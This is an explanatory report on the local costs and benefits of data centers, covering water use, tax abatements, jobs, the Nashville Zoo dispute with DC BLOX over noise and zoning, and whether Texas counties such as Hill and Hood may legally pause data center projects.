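For a town board, the queue is weak evidence of whether a data center will be built. It still affects electricity bills. If planners count on too many of the projects in it, customers may pay for power lines to sites where nothing is built, while counting on too few leaves power short and raises prices.

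### Two kinds of water use

A data center uses water directly on site, mostly for cooling, and indirectly at the power plants that supply it and the factories that make its chips. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a Pacific Institute brief, reports that indirect use is 2.4 to 12 times direct use. Indirect use depends on the power source, because wind turbines and solar panels need little water, while gas, coal and nuclear plants need more. In Texas, gas plants alone consumed 56 billion gallons in 2024, according to a Sierra Club analysis in Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026).

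Published figures on data center water use often confuse withdrawal with consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a data center takes in, and consumption is the part that does not return to the source, usually because it evaporates. The typical data center consumes 74% of what it withdraws. A town's water department has to plan for the withdrawal, but consumption matters more to people who share a river or aquifer.

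Cooley and Shimabuku collected figures on water withdrawals by 65 data centers around the world, mainly from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. Withdrawals ranged from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day. The median was 121,000 gallons a day, about as much as 400 American households use, and the average was 436,000 because a few sites used far more than the rest. About three-quarters of the water was drinkable. The sample probably leans toward large sites, and the data don't include each site's size in megawatts, so they can't be used to calculate water use per megawatt.

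Cooling methods explain much of the range in water use. Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water, which saves electricity but uses a lot of water, especially on hot days. Air cooling uses fans or chillers, which need little water but more power. Inside Climate News' *Texas Data Center Developers Play Offense on Water* reports that developers in the state now promote closed loops, which reuse the same fluid, as the answer to the water problem. But a data center with a closed loop may still use plenty of water if the fluid releases its heat through an evaporative cooling tower. Google's promise to make its new data centers both closed-loop and air-cooled, reported by the Texas Tribune (2026), is therefore a stronger commitment to limiting water use than a promise of a closed loop alone.

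American data centers consumed about 0.36 liters of water on site for each kilowatt-hour their computers used in 2023, while one estimate for AI data centers is 1.8 liters. At those rates, 100 megawatts of computers running for a full day would consume about 230,000 gallons or 1.1 million gallons, respectively. Dry cooling could bring on-site water use close to zero, although the extra electricity it requires may increase water use at a power plant elsewhere.

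The industry often cites a 2024 report from Virginia's legislative audit commission to argue that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Even if that is true of most data centers, it may not be true of a very large one that a town is considering. Large data centers also use the most water in hot weather, when everyone else does too. Water use on the hottest day is therefore a more useful figure for a town board than a yearly average, which can make a serious problem look small.

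### Hood County's water numbers

Hood County shows how hard it is to get a usable figure for data centers' water use. Martinez reported that the developer of Comanche Circle first asked for 150,000 gallons a day for one data center, then later said it would use less than 50,000 for three. The later figure covers only groundwater, so it doesn't rule out water from other sources.

The same developer says the three sites could draw up to 3 gigawatts. If all of that power went to computers that used water at the national average rate, they would consume nearly 7 million gallons a day. His figure for water use is less than 1% of that. This is possible if the cooling evaporates almost no water, but the county would need to see the cooling design to know. One site may have its own gas plant, in which case some of the water used to generate its power would come from Hood County or nearby instead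 of from the area around a distant power station.

Comanche Circle also needs 95 million gallons to flush and fill its system during a seven-year buildout, and a promise about daily use can exclude that water. Averaged over the seven years, it comes to about 37,000 gallons a day, nearly as much as the developer says all three sites would use in normal operation.

He argued that two nearby golf courses use more water per acre than his three projects combined. This may be right, but Comanche Circle alone covers 2,100 acres, and a site that large can use little water per acre and still draw a lot from the aquifer.

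Most of the county's other filings left out power use, so they could not be checked even this far. Without that number, nobody can work out how much heat the cooling system must remove, how much water the power plants would need, or what lines the utility would have to build. If a board can demand only one figure from a developer, it should probably be power use.

### Why Texas cannot fill the gap

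Data centers account for less than 1% of the water used in Texas, compared with about 7% for manufacturing, according to the UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026). That small statewide share doesn't rule out strain on a county whose wells are running low. Alvarez and colleagues found a measurable rise in withdrawals from public water supplies in American counties where data centers grew.

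Texas tried to get better data by surveying operators on their water, cooling and electricity. Fewer than a third of the state's 341 data centers had answered by late June (Hunt, 2026, *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*). Some may have ignored the survey, but others may never have received it, because state officials have no complete list of operators (Inside Climate News, *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*).

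The public may not see the most useful part of the answers, which is where each data center is located. In October the Public Utility Commission sued the state attorney general's office to keep each data center's county and water planning region secret, saying that their release could help terrorists (Martinez and Goldenstein (2026), in *PUC sues Paxton's office over release of data center records*). Without the county, residents cannot compare a data center's water use with the local supply. Energy Capital HTX also reports that, according to the research group HARC, data centers that opened in 2025 will not appear in the State Water Plan until 2032.

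Data centers drain water supplies in some places and with some cooling systems, but in Texas nobody outside the companies can tell which. This lack of figures is the best factual argument for a pause, provided the board uses the time to get them.

### What a county keeps of the tax revenue

Developers' promises about taxes usually start with the tax base, which is the value of taxable property, not the revenue a county receives. One company told Hood County's commissioners that it might add $5 billion to $20 billion to the county's tax base. At an assumed county tax rate of 30 cents per $100 of value, that would bring in $15 million to $60 million a year. Even the lower amount would be about $240 a year for each of the county's 62,000 residents.

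The same developers often ask for an abatement, which waives some or all of the property tax for several years. If Hood County waived 70%, the $15 million would shrink to $4.5 million. With a full waiver, the county would collect nothing until the waiver ended, and the first servers might be old by then. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last about five years, so the taxable value can fall quickly unless the company keeps buying new ones.

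According to a lawsuit over two other Hood County projects, they would raise the county's tax revenue by $3 billion. At the same assumed rate, the county would need $1 trillion of property to collect that in one year, so the figure must either cover many decades or refer to the tax base.

States give up revenue too, mainly by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Counties have little say in the exemption because the legislature grants it. Virginia loses sales tax on the same equipment that Loudoun County collects property tax on, so a county can gain financially even if the state as a whole does not.

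Tax breaks influence where some types of data center are built more than others. For technology companies' own hyperscale campuses, incentives are worth about 2% of the construction cost, and the companies choose sites for their power, land and fiber. For colocation data centers, whose owners rent out space to other companies, incentives are worth 62% of the construction cost. A county with good power and fiber can probably refuse an abatement to a hyperscale developer without losing the project. Refusing one to a colocation company is riskier, though Brookings finds that colocation data centers create the fewest jobs.

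There is little good evidence on the net effect of data centers on local budgets, and Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, found no published study that isolates it. The claim that data centers raise tax revenue is believable where a county taxes the equipment at its full rate, but each county has to calculate the net effect for itself, including the cost of roads, water and emergency services.

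### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

One data center plan in Hood County shows 2,000 construction workers at the peak and 220 permanent employees afterward. Project Patriot came with a promise of 60 permanent jobs. These numbers are typical for the industry. The lawsuit over the two other projects claims they would create 60,000 jobs, almost one for every county resident.

Large job estimates often come from economic models that start with the people who work at the site. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the models then add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on all these workers' spending. If a model adds two jobs for each direct one, 220 direct jobs become 660 in total. Some reports also count a builder who works for five years as five "job-years," which readers can easily mistake for five jobs. The models generally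 don't account for where the workers come from. If a technician leaves the local phone company for the data center, employment in the county rises only if the phone company replaces her.

Hicks estimated the net gain in jobs in Texas by comparing employment in counties before and after a data center opened with employment in counties that had none, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2024. Each opening added about 195 jobs in nonresidential construction. He found no statistically detectable gain in the information sector, which includes the data centers' own staff. This is probably because the data centers employed too few people to show up in the county's numbers, or because other information jobs disappeared at the same time.

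For Brookings, the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places with completed data centers, about 1,500 facilities, with places where developers had announced one and then canceled it. Both groups had what developers look for, so differences between them are more likely to come from the data centers themselves. Employment in data processing rose 56% over ten years after the first large data center opened, which is only about 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change. Home prices rose 2% to 5% on average, which is good for owners and bad for renters, though homes right next to a site may have lost value.

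Yue and Zeng are more optimistic, finding that total employment rises by about 3.5% after a data center opens. In a county with 100,000 jobs, that would be 3,500 jobs, many times the data center's own staff, so some of the growth might have happened anyway. Bahar and Wright found that counties with data centers were already growing faster than others before the data centers were built. Yue and Zeng find no measurable job gain outside metropolitan areas, where companies have to bring in most of their contractors and specialists from elsewhere. But Georgia Tech reports a small drop in unemployment there.

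Rural counties where developers now want to build can come out ahead if they collect the property tax, but waiving it in return for jobs is usually a poor trade. If Hood County's commissioners agree to a waiver, they should write the 220 permanent jobs into the contract and take back the waiver if the company does not fill them.

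## Harm to close neighbors and the Nashville Zoo dispute

A data center's effects on electric bills and tax revenue are spread across a whole county or region, but its noise, exhaust, lights and runoff mostly affect the people next door. Even a small building can cause trouble if it is close enough. The best-known dispute of this kind in June 2026 was over a site beside the Nashville Zoo, close to the zoo's clouded leopards.

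### The plan and the petition

The developer was DC BLOX, the Atlanta company that published its ten-part Community Commitment later in the year. According to its page on the project, DC BLOX wanted to build a single-story, 10-megawatt, 69,200-square-foot data center in Grassmere Business Park, which has had office buildings since the mid-1980s. It would replace two office buildings that were once Asurion's headquarters. Part of one already housed a data center.

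Stan (2026) reported in *Nashville Zoo says a proposed AI data centre could stop its endangered* that the site was about 50 yards from the zoo's animals. The zoo has about 3,000 animals and drew 1.4 million visitors in 2025. Its chief executive, Rick Schwartz, told ABC11 that it has bred more clouded leopards than any other zoo (*Nashville Zoo fights proposed data center next door*, 2026). It is planning a $65 million Indonesian exhibit with more of the leopards. Its leaders had also hoped to use the neighboring lot for a children's education and conservation center, so they had an interest in the land apart from the animals' welfare.

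DC BLOX did not talk to the zoo before the plan became public. According to the Nashville Scene, the zoo learned of the project from a news article on May 20, although the mayor's economic development office had met the company by March and declined to offer it incentives. The zoo started a petition on June 3 that had 19,852 signatures a day later (News Channel 5). The country singer Brad Paisley urged his fans to sign. The total was about 375,000 by June 10 and had passed 533,700 by June 29. People could sign from anywhere, so the total is better evidence of how far the story had spread than of what Nashville residents thought.

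The proposed Nashville data center is too small to fit the label "mega" used in *Nashville Zoo leads fight against mega AI data center* (Hale, 2026). The building would cover 1.6 acres of a 23.5-acre site, while Meta has a 900-acre data center site in nearby Gallatin, according to the Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*. Comanche Circle in Texas would be more than twice the size of Meta's site. The Nashville building would need less than 1% as much power as Project Aquila in Hill County, and it would have slightly less floor area than the expansion DataBank wants in Orangetown.

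However, DC BLOX originally planned more than one building. Akers (2026), in *Proposed Data Center Near Zoo Could Be Larger Than Initially Reported*, raised the possibility of a larger project on June 8. Later accounts disagree about the floor area. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *America's AI hunger has reached the Nashville Zoo*, gives 261,000 square feet for a second building, the Nashville Scene describes a facility of roughly 202,000 square feet, and the Washington Examiner's *Nashville Zoo data center faces stark opposition from community* reports two additional buildings. They agree more closely that power would reach about 50 megawatts with an on-site substation. The company's cost estimate of more than $700 million also points to a larger campus, since that is about $14 million per megawatt at 50 megawatts but $70 million at 10. Opponents were therefore right to ask about the expansion,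 though even at 50 megawatts the project would have been small compared with the new rural campuses.

The Metropolitan Planning Commission met on June 11 to consider a zoning ordinance for data centers. More than 100 people spoke against having them in their community, and after six hours the commission put off a decision until June 25, according to Hauser of News Channel 5. It then recommended two bills to the Metro Council, which governs Nashville and Davidson County together. One would set permanent rules for data centers. The other, a moratorium that was still only a proposal in June, would pause new projects until those rules were in place.

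### How a small data center can disturb its neighbors

A rural campus can have hundreds of yards of empty land around its machines, but if the Nashville site were square, even a machine at its center would be less than 170 yards from the nearest boundary. This distance matters because sound from a single machine in the open falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Moving the machine from 50 yards away to 100 reduces the noise by as many decibels as moving it from half a mile to a mile.

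Most of the noise comes from cooling. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and fans and chillers have to remove it day and night. The consultancy Ramboll (2023) modeled the sound of a data center in Fairfax County, Virginia, and put the rooftop exhaust fans at 91 decibels at full speed. If that is a fan's total sound output, one fan in the open would produce about 50 decibels at 50 yards, and ten would produce about 60, roughly the level of a conversation. The level at a zoo enclosure could be lower, because buildings, terrain and soft ground weaken sound and the fans in Ramboll's model point upward. It could be higher if there were more fans. Nobody can do this calculation properly for Nashville without a list of DC BLOX's equipment.

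Low-frequency sound is harder to control. Noise rules usually use the dB(A) scale, which gives less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it poorly. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, the scale subtracts about 26 decibels, so a pure hum at that pitch could reach 91 decibels before a meter showed 65 dB(A). Its sound waves are about 18 feet long, so they bend over a garden wall that would block a higher whine. Neighbors may therefore complain about a building that passes its noise test. A building may also pass because the inspector came on a quiet day, as in Orangetown.

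Data centers normally keep diesel generators for power failures, and operators test them regularly. If a 10-megawatt building had five generators and ran each one alone for half an hour a month, the neighbors would hear a generator for only 30 hours a year, but the engines are loud and their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles. A long blackout would be worse, since all the generators could run for days.

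The servers would also give off 10 megawatts of heat, as much as about 6,700 household space heaters. Most of it would rise and mix with the air above the roof, so heat is probably a minor problem at this size. Light is a more serious concern next to a zoo, because security lamps stay on all night and some animals time their activity and breeding by darkness. It is also the easiest problem to fix, by shielding the lamps and pointing them away from the enclosures.

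Rain runs quickly off roofs and pavement and carries oil and dirt with it. One inch of rain on a 69,200-square-foot roof is about 43,000 gallons. Akers reported that runoff from the site could reach waterways on zoo land that were already degrading. But the lot already has two office buildings, so any increase in runoff depends on how much hard surface the project would add and whether ponds or drains would hold the water back. Demolition and construction may be the riskiest period, because rain can wash bare soil into a stream.

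### What noise might do to the animals

Schwartz said the zoo's clouded leopards are "very sensitive to mechanical noises and light infiltration." The zoo he leads has bred 50 of them, so his opinion deserves weight, even though he is a party to the dispute. Research on other zoo animals gives his claim some support. At the San Diego Zoo, researchers followed two giant pandas for several years and found more agitated behavior and higher stress hormones on louder days. Clouded leopards also seem sensitive to their surroundings. In North American zoos, biologists found higher stress hormones in those that were on public display or could see large predators nearby.

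Neither finding shows what would happen in Nashville. The panda study covered only two animals. They seemed more disturbed by short, loud noises than by prolonged moderate noise, which suggests that demolition and generator tests would be worse for animals than the steady hum of fans. The leopard research shows that housing matters to the species, but it did not test industrial noise. Cats hear much higher-pitched sounds than people do, so a fan or power converter that seems quiet to an inspector may be louder to a leopard.

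The zoo's own success is also evidence that its leopards can tolerate some city noise. They have bred at its present location, where it has been since 1997, beside a business park and near other industrial land. This evidence would be more useful if anyone had published the sound levels at the enclosures or the size of the data center already in the park. Bavto (2026), in *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*, found no public figure for that data center's capacity and judged that the new building would be on a materially different scale.

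In a joint letter to the city and the company in June, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Southern Environmental Law Center, two environmental groups, wrote that noise and light could disrupt breeding and that serious disruption of a protected species would be illegal. The Endangered Species Act carries "substantial civil and criminal penalties," according to the Center for Biological Diversity. The letter also covers the Nashville crayfish, which lives in Mill Creek and its tributaries near the site, according to the local public radio station WPLN (2026). Muddy runoff seems a more likely danger to the crayfish than noise. But the law would apply only if the project did significant harm, and the groups argued that it might without measuring whether it would.

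The zoo relied mostly on a different argument, about who should bear the risk. In its petition, the Nashville Zoo asks, "How are we to know" that the data center will not do irreversible damage? No developer could fully answer that before building, and a city that required an answer for every project would approve very little. But the argument is stronger than usual here because the zoo cannot easily move, while a 10-megawatt data center can go on many other industrial lots. The zoo's rarest animals also have few replacements. Fewer than 200 Amur leopards, another species at the zoo, remain in the wild.

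A reasonable test would have recorded sound at the enclosures for several months, including frequencies people can't hear, and tracked stress hormones in the animals' droppings before and during construction. This would have given both sides a baseline and might have been finished within an ordinary moratorium.

### DC BLOX's answers

DC BLOX replied that the Nashville data center would be a "digital connectivity hub," not an "AI factory," and that the same kind of infrastructure lets artists like Paisley stream their music. It added that the land was industrial, a data center had already operated there, and the project would bring investment and tax revenue.

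To limit noise, the company promised sound-reducing enclosures and buffers, with the loudest equipment farthest from the neighbors. On July 7, DC BLOX (2026) offered a contractual limit of 65 dB(A) at the property line, compared with the 85 dB(A) that the zoning allowed. This would cut the permitted sound energy by 99%, and most people would hear the lower level as about a quarter as loud. The company also offered an audiology assessment and planned concrete walls and landscaping along the border with the zoo.

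DC BLOX said 65 dB(A) was within the range of sound already present in the area. That may be true, but the loudest sounds in such a range can be brief, like a passing truck, while a cooling system may run all night. A limit in dB(A) also does little to limit low-frequency hum, for the reason above.

The company said it would draw 200,000 gallons of water once for cooling and then reuse it. It promised to pay for all its electricity and any new power equipment it needed. A new Tennessee law already requires data center developers to pay for their own infrastructure. Schwartz told ABC News he worried that a power outage could shut down the zoo's life-support systems (Good Morning America (2026)).

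The company also said it would not generate power on site. Taken literally, this would rule out backup generators, but the company had separately offered concessions on emissions, so it probably meant only that it would not build a gas plant to run the data center. The zoo would have needed a clearer promise, including a limit on how many hours backup generators could be tested.

Mayor Freddie O'Connell had attended the meeting where DC BLOX said it discussed these commitments. He called the company's account of their collaboration "divorced from reality" and suspected that it had timed the account to influence the council's votes that night. The specific promises were still better than most that developers make, because an inspector could check the noise limit with a meter, but like the others they had to go into a contract.

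### What the old zoning allowed

Nashville's code did not define data centers. The site was in an Industrial Warehouse District, which allowed offices and warehouses by right, so DC BLOX needed permits from city staff but not a council vote. Metro's zoning administrator first classified the project as an office after talks with the company in March. After receiving floor plans on July 17, he reclassified it as a warehouse, describing the plan as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers," according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

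Neither label fits well, because an office has people working in it and a warehouse does not normally need 10 megawatts of power or fans that run all night. Courtney Johnston, the council member for the area, argued that a telecommunications facility was the closest match in the old code, according to Axios' *Opposition to data center near Nashville Zoo grows as city plays catch-up* (2026). She and the zoo both challenged the classification in June. As in Orangetown, the decision had depended on one official's reading of an old code.

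Johnston proposed a 90-day moratorium and said Nashville needed to define data centers and decide where they could go and how large they could be. She did not want to ban them from the county. The zoo's chairman, Butch Spyridon, likewise told CoStar News that his board did not necessarily oppose data centers in general, only those near neighborhoods, schools and a zoo.

Council member Rollin Horton's ordinance, which the council passed unanimously on July 21, set detailed rules for data centers where the city had no specific ones before. It bans data centers above 500,000 square feet, and smaller ones need a special exception and a public hearing, according to BTW Media. New data centers are limited mainly to heavy-industrial areas and must be at least half a mile from homes, schools, parks and other sensitive places. They must use closed-loop cooling, and the ordinance restricts on-site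 generators that produce emissions. The council's amendments added noise limits and required public reports on water and power use (News Channel 5).

The DC BLOX campus would apparently have stayed under the 500,000-square-foot limit even with its expansion. But the half-mile (880-yard) rule excludes it, because the animals are about 50 yards from the site, and better walls or quieter fans would not change that. A fixed distance is a crude way to limit noise because it treats quiet and loud buildings the same, but it spares the city disputes over each building's equipment.

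The ordinance could stop the zoo project only if it applied to plans that the company, DC BLOX, had already filed. A recent change to Tennessee's vested rights law gave the company a serious argument that the ordinance did not apply to them. DC BLOX's lawyer had told the planning commission in June, "This building is vested. They are going to build it there."

### From the July offer to the December ruling

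DC BLOX bought the property for $23 million about a week before the council's vote. This weakens its complaint that the city changed the rules after it had invested, because the company knew when it bought the land that the council was about to decide on new rules. It may have had little choice if it had already signed a contract to buy. In June, before the sale closed, a spokesperson said the company had "secured" the land.

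The same night it passed the ordinance, the council approved a pause on data center permits until December 1. The pause gave staff time to prepare for applications under the ordinance's permanent rules. It also prevented DC BLOX from getting the permits it needed to demolish the offices or start building.

The company then offered a compromise in which it would keep the 10-megawatt building, drop a planned 40-megawatt expansion and give the zoo part of the land, according to Praino (2026), in *Nashville Zoo Rejects DC Blox Data Center MOU*. The zoo's board unanimously refused at an emergency meeting on July 23. Schwartz said a data center so close to vulnerable species, schools and neighborhoods "has not been proven safe."

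The offer would have cut the planned power by four-fifths and given the zoo some of the land it had hoped to use. The zoo's refusal suggests it cared about more than the land. Two days after the council's vote, the zoo had good reason to think it could stop the project completely, but refusing was also risky. If DC BLOX later won in court, the zoo would have a data center next door and might have no contract to limit its noise.

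Metro could also stop the project by taking the land through eminent domain, a government's power to buy private property for public use without the owner's consent. On August 4 the council voted 27–5 to allow this if negotiations failed. The city says it needs the site for offices, warehouses and training. Bavto warns that a court could call that reason a pretext, as a Massachusetts court did in 2024 when the town of Nahant tried to take land to stop a university's expansion. Taking the land could also be expensive. The city's analysis valued the property at $37.4 million, so DC BLOX might make more than $14 million on land it had owned for a few months.

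DC BLOX sued Metro in federal court on August 11. According to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026), the company claimed that the moratorium violated its right to equal protection and quoted officials who had promised to use "every tool" against its project. The complaint had some substance because Johnston had proposed the pause in response to the company's application. But a city can learn of a gap in its code from one project and then close it for everyone, and the new rules apply across the county. In October a judge largely dismissed the suit and refused to block the city's rules while the case continued. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company can try again, and it rested partly on the company's inconsistent account of what property right it had lost, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The company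 went back to court, and a hearing was scheduled for December 1, but the result is unconfirmed.

The pause expired that same day. On December 3 the Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that DC BLOX could not build under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). The zoo's representative, a former zoning administrator, had argued that the company had no vested right because it never received a building permit. DC BLOX's lawyer replied that the company was "vested in a use," which did not require a permit. The current zoning administrator sided with the company, although he said he loved the new ordinance. "You can't change the rules midstream," he told the board (The Nashville Focal, 2026, *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo*). The board's chairman called the state law "weirdly written" but voted with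 the zoo.

DC BLOX can appeal to the county's chancery court but had not decided whether to when the hearing ended. The company cannot build a data center on the site unless a court reverses the ruling or the council changes its ordinance.

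## Whether Texas counties may stop a data center

Most Texas counties have no zoning power, unlike Nashville's government, which could write new rules for data centers because it has zoning power over all of Davidson County. When commissioners in those Texas counties try to stop a data center, the first dispute is over whether they have the legal authority. Developers have been winning that dispute so far. Hill County repealed its pause 23 days after passing it, and Hood County's commissioners twice rejected one, partly because they feared a lawsuit. But Hood County has a special state law that other counties lack, and no court has decided whether that law allows a pause.

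### City land and county land

A Texas county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, and any that those powers necessarily imply. A statute lets counties set weight limits on their roads, for example, and a county would need similar authority to forbid a type of building. Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, says the state treats counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers." Cities have much broader powers. San Marcos used its zoning power to ban new data centers, and a state statute lets a city stop accepting permit applications during a temporary moratorium. The Legislature has given zoning power to a few counties, and counties can regulate how owners divide land into lots. In most of rural Texas, though, a landowner doesn't need the county's permission to put up an industrial building.

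Developers are moving into unincorporated areas, where local government has the least say. Martinez reports that only 12% of the state's 335 existing data centers are in these areas, compared with nearly half of the 248 or more that companies plan to build. Experts told her that the path to construction is easier there. Light regulation is probably only part of the reason, since rural land is also cheap and a 2,100-acre campus like Comanche Circle would hardly fit inside a city.

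### The solar farm opinion

The closest thing Texas has to an official answer comes from a dispute over solar farms. In 2022, residents of Franklin County, east of Dallas, pressed their commissioners to impose a 180-day moratorium on commercial solar farms. The county attorney warned that it would be unenforceable, and the commissioners later rescinded it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don't have the power to ban solar farms*. The county attorney then asked the state attorney general's office whether such a moratorium would be valid.

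Interim Attorney General Angela Colmenero replied in the Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) that she had found no statute that specifically lets a county pause solar development. She then considered the more general laws that the county and its supporters had cited. Some of these let commissioners control traffic on county roads, set load limits and require a bond against road damage, and solar companies must obey such rules. But Colmenero concluded that a court would probably strike down a moratorium that used road laws to control anything besides the use of roads.

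The other law, on public health, allows commissioners to "enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health." Colmenero read "enforce" to mean making people obey an existing law. She pointed out that when the Legislature wanted counties to have both powers, as with road rules, it wrote "make and enforce." Under that reading, a county can use the health law only to enforce an existing health rule, not to create a moratorium.

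By the same reasoning, if a county can't use its road and health powers to stop a solar farm, it can't use them to stop a data center, unless the data center would break an existing health law. This was a serious problem for Hill County, whose commissioners cited public health and safety when they passed their pause.

The opinion has limits. Gary Smith, a lawyer for the Franklin County residents, said that it "has no legal effect whatsoever." He was right that it does not bind judges, but they can still find it persuasive, and a county that ignores it gives a developer an easy first exhibit. (Some counties take the risk anyway. In February 2026 commissioners in Van Zandt County unanimously approved a moratorium on solar, wind and battery projects.)

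Colmenero also considered only the road and health laws and expressly set aside a county's other regulatory powers. She noted that a moratorium usually suspends an existing system of permits, and that Franklin County had not said which permits it would suspend. Hill County had a similar problem. Developers there did not have to tell the county what they planned to build, so its "pause" was closer to a new prohibition. Hood County did have something to suspend, because it already had a system for reviewing industrial plans.

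### Hill County's 23 days

Hill County's commissioners voted 3–2 on May 12 for a moratorium, knowing they might lose in court. The county attorney, David Holmes, had warned them that it could bring a lawsuit, The Texas Tribune reported. County Judge Shane Brassell knew of at least eight data centers in development, but only because he had heard about farmers selling their land. Developers called Commissioner Jim Holcomb as late as 10 p.m. the night before the vote to ask for his support. He voted for the moratorium and hoped state leaders would see it as "a plea for help" rather than defiance.

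Brassell said other county judges had been waiting for someone to go first. Paterson thought Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and the commissioners wanted to study the risks to health and safety, though he added that Texas had no good test case. An end date and a study are good reasons for a court to find a moratorium reasonable, but they only help a government that has the power to pass one. No statute obviously gave Hill County that power.

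RCM Hill, the developer of Project Aquila, sued on May 27 in the federal court for the Western District of Texas and asked for $100 million. The simplest of the claims listed by K&L Gates was that the county had exceeded its authority, which would make the moratorium void. RCM Hill argued that Texas counties have no general power to protect the public's health and welfare, and that no statute authorizes them to pause data centers or any other development. K&L Gates called this the main and perhaps the strongest argument against a Texas county. RCM Hill could have won on this claim without proving that it had lost money.

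The $100 million depended mainly on a different claim, that the county had taken the company's property. The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and courts sometimes apply this to a regulation that leaves the owner in possession but destroys the property's value. RCM Hill argued the point in two ways:

- It claimed a "per se" taking, which means that the regulation had removed all economically viable use of the property. A court that agrees does not weigh the government's reasons.
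- It also claimed a taking under the test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about a New York railroad terminal. Judges weigh the owner's economic loss, the expectations on which the owner had invested, and the nature of the government's action.

The per se claim looks weak. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, because the land would recover its value when the halt ended. Hill County's pause was to last a year, and owners could still farm or sell the land in the meantime. The *Penn Central* claim was stronger, because RCM Hill had signed contracts to buy land in a county with no zoning and could reasonably expect to build. But RCM Hill had spent less than $1 million, so it would have had trouble proving that it had lost $100 million.

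The company also claimed that the county had acted arbitrarily, denied it a fair process, and interfered with existing contracts in violation of the Texas constitution. It sued individual commissioners as well as the county. Legal fees give a rural government reason to give in even if it expects to win on most of the claims.

On June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued, the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium. KERA News reported that they wanted to protect taxpayers from liability. Repeal stopped the possible damages from growing, but it did not necessarily end the company's claim to compensation for the 23 days the moratorium had lasted. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) said the county's haste appeared to confirm that Texas counties lack broad power to halt projects, but the haste is better evidence of how much a lawsuit can cost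 a county. RCM Hill later dropped its suit, so no judge ruled on the county's authority.

Brassell still called the moratorium a success. He told Goldenstein that some of the less desirable developers had left the county and that the delay had given commissioners time to write new requirements. Chip Joslin, a commissioner in nearby Somervell County, said it had also brought several developers into negotiations. Both men sympathized with the pause and neither named the companies, but it is believable that some developers left. One with little money or land might well leave after a hostile vote, even one the county was about to reverse.

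### Whether the checklist binds anyone

Hill County replaced the moratorium with a checklist and a review process for major industrial projects. Developers must give the county details of each project's infrastructure, traffic and resource use before they go ahead. Brassell believes the new process has a stronger legal basis than the moratorium because it relies on several state statutes. K&L Gates reports that the county's authority for the new process is also in question.

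Like the moratorium, each item on the checklist needs a statute that authorizes it. Traffic is the safest item, because even Colmenero's opinion describes county power over roads as substantial. Counties also commonly deal with drainage and the division of land into lots. A county's authority is less certain if it demands figures for water and electricity use and then delays a project because it doesn't like them. A developer who refused to supply those figures could force the county to sue or back down.

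Most developers will probably fill in the checklist anyway, since a few weeks of paperwork cost less than a lawsuit. The county now has a way to learn about projects it used to hear of by rumor, which was much of what the moratorium's supporters wanted, but it still has no clear power to refuse a project. Residents raised their concerns with the commissioners again in late June, and the commissioners took no action (Belefanti, 2026, *Hill County Commissioners take no action on data centers; ESD Commissioners resign*).

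### Hood County's special law

Unlike most Texas counties, Hood County can regulate development in its unincorporated areas to protect the watershed that drains into Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. The Legislature gave the county's commissioners this power in 1999, under Chapter 231, Subchapter K of the Local Government Code. Because of this law, an industrial developer there must submit a concept plan, which outlines the project, and later a detailed site development plan.

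In January 2026 a citizen advisory group recommended that Hood County pause data centers while it studied them. A draft order, the Commissioners Court's *Approving Amendments to the Hood County Development Permit Regulations* (2026), cited Subchapter K as its authority. It would have stopped the county from processing concept plans, site plans and permits for all industrial developments. It would also have added a section on moratoriums to the county's rules, which suggests that the existing rules did not provide for one.

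The commissioners first voted on a six-month pause on February 10, at an eight-hour meeting. Just before the vote, County Attorney Matt Mills read out a letter that two Republican legislators, Senator Paul Bettencourt of Houston and Representative Jared Patterson of Frisco, had sent to Paxton that day. The legislators asked Paxton to "investigate" any county that tried to impose a moratorium and to "explore any necessary legal actions." The commissioners rejected the pause 3–2. Dave Eagle, the commissioner who had proposed it, called the message "a threat letter," The Texas Tribune reported.

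Bettencourt and Patterson made two legal arguments. The first was the ordinary rule that a county has only the powers that the constitution or a statute expressly grants it. The second relied on House Bill 2559, a 2025 law they sponsored to regulate moratoriums by cities. They wrote that the law would have covered counties too if counties had the same power, according to *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers* in Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site. This is good evidence of what the sponsors believed in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what a different Legislature meant to give Hood County in 1999.

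Representative Shelby Slawson, a Republican whose district includes Hood County, wrote to Paxton the same day. She agreed that her colleagues were "technically correct" about counties in general, according to Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers Respond to Hood County Data Center Controversy*, but argued that they had overlooked Subchapter K, which "expressly" gives Hood County regulatory authority. She also called the attorney general opinion they had cited "inapplicable." If her colleagues meant the solar opinion, she had a good point, because Colmenero had not considered a county with its own development law.

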